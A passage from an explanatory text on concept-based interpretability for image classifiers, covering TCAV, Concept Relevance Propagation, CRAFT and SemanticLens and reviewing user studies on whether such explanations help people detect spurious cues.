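Some newer methods interpret the class outputs instead of hidden units. In *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, and the classifier's probability for a class guides the next description. The process needs only the output probabilities, so it also works on commercial systems whose weights are secret. The researchers used the descriptions to find spurious correlations in classifiers trained on Waterbirds, a standard test dataset in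 which the background correlates with the type of bird, and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces.

Such a description is still a hypothesis. If pictures generated from "a lake with reeds" get a high probability for "waterbird", the network may be relying on the background, or the generator may have added a duck. Checking the pictures for birds, or putting the same bird on different backgrounds, would distinguish these explanations.

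### From a suspicion to a finding

In all three cases where researchers found a cue they had not planted, they came to suspect it through different methods but confirmed it by changing the input.

| Cue | Source of the suspicion | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Source tag for "horse" | Heatmaps of individual photographs | Cutting the tag out of horse photographs and pasting it onto a car |
| Padding for "aeroplane" | A group of similar heatmaps found by SpRAy | Changing the padding |
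| Written words in CLIP | Units that respond to both objects and text | Adding text to pictures of other things |

The confirmations differ in scope. The Ferrari example shows only that a tag can change one decision. Only about a fifth of the horse photographs had a tag, so the classifier must have recognised many of the others by different means. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues measures how much a network relies on a cue in general, and the same count would work for dollar signs in CLIP. Computing it requires no heatmap or knowledge of the units, but someone must already have thought of the cue.

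## Explaining one decision by concepts as well as places

Heatmaps mark places without naming what the network detected there, and a unit's label doesn't show whether the thing it names mattered for a particular photograph. Several methods combine the two approaches by naming the things a network detected in one image, estimating how much each contributed to the score, and usually marking where each one is.

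### Splitting the score among labelled units

The simplest method needs a class score that is a weighted sum of unit activations. In their longer account of Network Dissection, Zhou and colleagues added up each unit's activation map to get one number, xₙ, and trained a linear classifier on these numbers. The score for a class is then

s = Σ wₙxₙ,

where wₙ is the weight of unit n, and each term is that unit's contribution. To explain an answer, they ranked the units by wₙxₙ, listed the labels of the top ones, and outlined the area where each was most active.

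For a photograph classified as "fishing", the top units were labeled person, tree, river and water. When the classifier mistook a photograph of gardening for "cutting vegetables", one of the top units was a table unit that had responded to the ground. A heatmap could have highlighted the ground, but not shown why bare ground counted as evidence for cutting vegetables.

Here is an invented example with three units, for the photograph of the ski slope, the firs and the chalet:

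| Unit label | Activation | Weight for "ski resort" | Contribution | Weight for "glacier" | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| snow | 6 | 1.5 | 9 | 1.7 | 10.2 |
| tree | 4 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| house | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Total | | | 12 | | 8 |

Snow contributes 9 of the 12 points for "ski resort". But it contributes even more to "glacier", so it can't be why the network scored "ski resort" higher. The trees and the house account for that, contributing 3.2 and 2 points more to "ski resort" than to "glacier". Ranking the concepts for the winning class alone would not show this.

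Suppose the snow unit really responds to any large white area, and every such area in the labelled images happened to be snow. The arithmetic is still exact because the unit did contribute 9 points, but the statement "snow contributed 9 points" is false, and checking the numbers would not reveal the mistake. Someone who believed the statement would expect the score to fall from 12 to 3 if white salt replaced the snow, but it would stay at 12.

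The sum is exact only where units feed directly into the class score, which in an ordinary network means the last layer. In *NeuroView*, Barberan, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2021) changed the architecture so that every unit in every layer feeds one linear classifier, and trained the new network from scratch. They added up the classifier's weights for all units with the same Network Dissection label. For "ballroom", chequered textures had the largest positive total and sky had the most negative. For "barn", sky had the largest positive total. On ten scene classes, the altered ResNet-18 was right 93.1% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary one.

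These weights are easy to misread because they cover only a unit's direct link to the answer. An early unit also affects later units that feed the classifier, so a unit with a weight of zero could still strongly influence the answer. The method also explains only the new network, so it doesn't help someone who has to explain one already in use.

### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

If no single unit matches the concept of interest, the user can define it with example images. This is the idea behind TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced:

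1. Collect images that show the concept, such as striped things, and a set of random images. Thirty examples of the concept can be enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations in one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept activation vector, v.
4. For an image x, compute how fast the class score changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

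   S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v,

   where f(x) stands for the layer's activations and h for the rest of the network up to the class score.
5. Compute the TCAV score, the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

Unlike step 4, which concerns one decision, step 5 summarises a whole class. If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 90 of 100 zebra photographs, the TCAV score is 0.9. The TCAV score depends only on the sign of each change, so 90 tiny increases give the same result as 90 large ones.

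Even a meaningless set of images produces a direction, and that direction can get a high TCAV score. In the three-unit example, the gradient for "ski resort" is (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) for every photograph. An arbitrary direction such as (0.6, 0, −0.8) therefore gives S = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 each time, and a TCAV score of 1, the maximum. In a linear last layer, the score is always either 0 or 1.

Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random images, and use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. A meaningless direction should change from run to run and fail the test. In one layer, this check removed a spurious result in which dots seemed important for recognising zebras.

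The test does not protect against correlated concepts. If all the striped examples show animals, every run may learn a direction that partly represents "animal", and the result will be consistent but misleading. Kim and colleagues found such an association in a direction they learned for "CEO". When they sorted pictures of stripes by similarity to it, the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits in the CEO photographs.

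They also tested TCAV by writing captions on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and training four networks on versions in which different shares of the captions were wrong. To find out what each network relied on, they measured its accuracy on photographs without captions. All four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, and the TCAV scores were consistent with this. For cucumbers, the networks relied more on the picture when captions were less reliable, and the TCAV scores rose accordingly.

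TCAV helped explain why a network that grades diabetic eye disease often graded mild cases as moderate. The network's score for "mild" was sensitive to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. But the user has to think of the concept first, and TCAV does not show where the concept is in the image. Because S(x) is a gradient, it can also be zero for a concept that has saturated the score, as in the OR network.

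### A separate heatmap for each unit

Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP) adds the location. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start from LRP, which passes a class score back through the layers in proportion to each value's contribution. At a chosen layer, CRP keeps the relevance of one unit, sets that of all the others to zero, and continues down to the pixels. This replaces Rₖ in LRP's basic rule with

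δ(k, c) · Rₖ,

where the filter δ(k, c) is 1 if the value k belongs to the chosen unit c and 0 otherwise.

In the ski resort example, the three units have relevances of 9, 2 and 1. Filtering for the snow unit passes on only its relevance, so the values in its heatmap add up to 9. The three separate heatmaps add up to the ordinary LRP heatmap, whose values total 12. Applying another filter in a lower layer shows which earlier units supplied the snow unit's relevance.

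Splitting the heatmap can reveal evidence that cancels out in the total. Achtibat and colleagues found four units in a VGG-16 that respond to buttons and keys. On a photograph of a remote control, the units' activation maps were partly similar, but for the class "remote control", the two units for round buttons had positive relevance and the unit for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For a photograph of a laptop and the class "laptop", the signs were almost the reverse. A single heatmap would add these opposing values where they overlap.

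CRP presents each heatmap with example images for the unit, so a person can judge what the unit responds to. Most methods choose the images that activate the unit most. Achtibat and colleagues instead choose the images in which the unit was most relevant to the answer, because a unit can be very active without affecting the class score. For some units that responded to a watermark on a picture of a safe, the most activating images suggested "white strokes", while the most relevant ones suggested written characters.

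One of these units was also relevant for whistles, mops and can openers, whose photographs turned out to have similar watermarks. The network also used it to recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing it to eliminate the spurious cue could damage legitimate answers. The relevance scores had located the cue but did not show how much the network depended on it. The researchers tested this with an ablation, setting the 20 units most relevant to the watermark to zero one after another, and concluded that these units helped with "safe" but were not decisive.

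When a unit's example images are chosen by relevance, its apparent meaning and its share of the score both come from the same LRP calculation, so an unsuitable propagation rule can distort both in the same way. Choosing images by activation at least gives a description that does not depend on the attribution method.

### Letting the activations suggest the concepts

TCAV needs a list of concepts, and CRP treats each unit as one. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, look for combinations of units that recur in a class. They take all the images that the network assigns to the class, including its mistakes, and cut them into crops. The average activation of every unit for every crop forms a table A, with one row per crop and one column per unit. The method then approximates this table by a product of two smaller ones with no negative numbers, minimising

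½‖A − UWᵀ‖².

Each column of W is a concept, defined as a fixed mixture of units, and U lists how much of each concept is in each crop. If a concept is 2 parts "snow" unit and 1 part "tree" unit, a crop with activations of 4 for "snow" and 2 for "tree" has 2 of that concept. People name the concept by looking at the crops that contain the most of it.

Some of these concepts are hard to recognise because the layer has merged several things. For these, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops in which the concept is strongest and repeats the factorization in an earlier layer. To test whether this helps, Fel and colleagues asked people to find the odd one out among five crops. Accuracy rose from 70% to 75% for 36 machine-learning experts and from 61% to 67% for 37 lay people, but only the improvement for lay people was statistically significant.

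A concept that people recognise may still be one that the network ignores. To measure importance, the method multiplies the concept amounts by random numbers M between 0 and 1 and records the resulting class score, Y. The importance of concept i is its total Sobol index:

Sᵢ = E[Var(Y | all M except Mᵢ)] / Var(Y).

The numerator is the average variation that remains when every other concept is fixed. If Y = 3M₁ + M₂, the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. In tests on more than 100,000 images, removing concepts in order of their indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in order of their TCAV scores.

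The index includes interactions between concepts but does not identify them. The AND and OR networks from earlier have the same indices, because OR(M₁, M₂) equals 1 − AND(1 − M₁, 1 − M₂), and 1 − M has the same distribution as M.

Finally, CRAFT makes a heatmap for each concept by carrying an attribution method such as Grad-CAM back through the factorization. In one example, a ResNet-50 classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were "dirt", located on the ground, and "ski pants", located on the astronaut's legs. Fel and colleagues suggest that the second concept comes from photographs of people shovelling snow. This hypothesis is much more specific than one based only on a bright area over the legs, and editing the trousers would test it.

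The factorization only approximates the activations. If a logo appears in very few crops, leaving it out barely increases the approximation error, so it may get no concept of its own even if it determines the network's answer in those images.

### Searching a network for suspicious units

*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) combines automatic labels with CRP's relevance scores. For each unit, the method takes about 30 images that strongly activate it and crops them to the relevant part. A model such as CLIP turns each crop into a list of numbers, and the average of these lists represents the unit. A user can search for "watermark" or "palm tree" and get the units whose averages are most similar to the text. CRP's scores show which of those units contributed to a given answer.

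The researchers used this to audit how a ResNet-50 recognises oxen. They wrote one list of valid concepts, such as curved horns, and another of spurious ones. Some units relevant for "ox" matched horns or short, rough fur, while others matched palm trees, carts or an Indian person, presumably because many photographs show farmers with ox carts.

They then tested the suspicion with generated pictures that contained the spurious concepts but no ox. When each picture contained one concept, a real ox photograph had a probability above 98% of getting a higher "ox" score than a generated picture. This fell to 91% when they combined all three concepts, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for over half of those pictures. The background therefore pushes the network towards "ox", but a palm tree alone has little effect. The audit's relevance scores could not have shown this, because they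 measure what contributed when there was an ox in the picture.

In each of 26 other ImageNet classes, the audit found relevant units that matched no valid concept, such as a snow unit for "shovel". This result depends on the lists of valid concepts. If nobody had listed "hooves", a legitimate hoof unit would have counted as unexpected.

Averaging the example images can also hide that a unit responds to unrelated things. Dreyer and colleagues describe unit 179 in one layer as responding to long-furred animals on grass, and elsewhere trace the concept "Indian person" to a unit with the same number in the same layer. One of the two numbers may be a mistake. If both are correct, the average for this unit lies between two unrelated concepts and may match neither.

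### Errors from both sides

These methods can show differences that ordinary heatmaps miss. In the earlier example, two networks rely on the same logo, one through a unit for lettering and the other through a unit for blue. Their ordinary heatmaps might be identical, but CRP would show relevance passing through different units, and those units' example images would look different.

Naming the highlighted region does not have the same effect. In Hinns and Martens's rankings, "watermark" names part of the photograph, not a unit, so both networks would get the same name.

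A combined explanation also inherits the weaknesses of its parts. The concept names can be wrong for the same reasons as unit labels, and each concept's share depends on the baseline that the attribution method uses to represent absence. Even activation times weight has a baseline, which is zero. Suppose the network is used only on winter landscapes, where the snow unit's average activation is 5 and the other two units average 0. Compared with the average photograph, snow contributes 1.5 × (6 − 5) = 1.5 points rather than 9, while trees still contribute 2 and the house 1. Trees now come first, although only the baseline has changed.

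### Do people understand the network better?

An explanation can be accurate and still fail to help the person reading it. Kim and colleagues showed 50 people heatmaps for the networks trained on captioned photographs and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the network. Using heatmaps made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, people correctly judged which mattered more only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. The experiment is evidence against these heatmaps, but it does not show that TCAV helps, because participants did not see TCAV scores.

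*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested heatmaps as an aid to people classifying photographs together with an AI system. On ImageNet, heatmaps were no more effective than showing the most similar training images. On the harder task of telling dog breeds apart, people with heatmaps did worse than the AI system on its own.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested whether explanations help people notice errors. They ran 19 experiments with 50 participants each, 950 in total, and studied four methods. Grad-CAM and BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches, produce heatmaps. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are networks that compare parts of the image with prototypes, which are stored patches from training photographs. In one task, participants saw a single answer with its explanation and judged whether the answer was right.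 In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes, without the class names, and picked the correct class. The table gives their accuracy on photographs of birds.

| Task | Chance | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept a right answer | 50% | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Reject a wrong answer | 50% | 32.8% | 42.4% | 46.4% | 37.2% |
| Pick the true class when the network was right | 25% | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
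| Pick the true class when the network was wrong | 25% | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |

Participants believed more than half of the wrong answers with every method. The last row is harder to interpret, because when the network is wrong, a faithful explanation should make the wrong class look best supported. Asking participants which class the network chose is a fairer test. With Grad-CAM, they identified that class 69.2% of the time when the network was right and 53.6% when it was wrong. With BagNet, the figures were 50.4% and 30.0%, even though BagNet always chooses the class with the most evidence in its heatmap.

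The prototype results may understate what those networks can offer. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the activation values and grouped the prototypes by class, unlike the networks' own procedure. But Kim, Meister and colleagues had simplified ProtoTree because its full explanation, with up to ten decisions, overwhelmed people in a pilot study.

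Two experiments directly compare heatmaps with concept explanations. Achtibat and colleagues trained one network that relied on a black border around the image and one that did not. For each method, 25 participants judged from the explanations whether the border had affected the network's answer.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
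| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP was clearly better, but even with CRP, people thought the border had affected the decision in over a quarter of the cases where it had not. They also knew about the border in advance, so the study does not show that CRP reveals unsuspected cues. Participants found CRP's explanations the least clear. Those who saw Integrated Gradients were the most confident and the least accurate.

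The second comparison uses a protocol from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and explanations, then predicted its answers for seven new images without explanations. In two of the three tasks, the network got half of the images wrong, so knowing the right answer was not enough to predict the network's answer. Of the 1,150 people recruited, 723 passed the checks, or about 30 for each condition in each task.

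In the first task, a network distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. In the second, a network sorted leaves from two plant families that people could not tell apart by shape. In the third, a ResNet-50 often confused kit foxes with red foxes. Fel and colleagues later tested CRAFT and an older concept method, ACE, with the same protocol and compared their results with the original heatmap results. The table gives the average accuracy over the three rounds.

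| Explanation during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Map unrelated to the network | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | 84.8% | 60.0% |
| Integrated Gradients | 71.1% | 83.4% | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | 74.0% | 85.0% | 55.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 82.5% | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
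| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

The first column is the best evidence for showing concepts together with their locations. Concepts alone did about as well as Grad-CAM, and adding their locations raised accuracy by almost 10 points. For the leaves, CRAFT's lead over SmoothGrad is only about one point, too small to be meaningful with groups of this size. ACE did worse there than any of the heatmaps, so concepts are not always more helpful than heatmaps.

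Colin, Fel and colleagues also found that a standard faithfulness measure, the fall in the class score when highlighted pixels are deleted, did not predict which heatmaps help people. Some of the methods that scored best on it were among the least useful. Nguyen and colleagues found that automatic scores correlated poorly with how well people and the AI system performed together.

No explanation helped people predict the network's answers for the foxes. Colin, Fel and colleagues suspected that the heatmaps failed because they highlight places that look alike in both species, and people need to know what the network detects there. CRAFT was designed to show this, but its users did no better than people given no explanation. This may be because a concept such as "ear" is still too coarse. To predict the network's answer, people would have to know which shape or colour of ear counts towards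 "kit fox".
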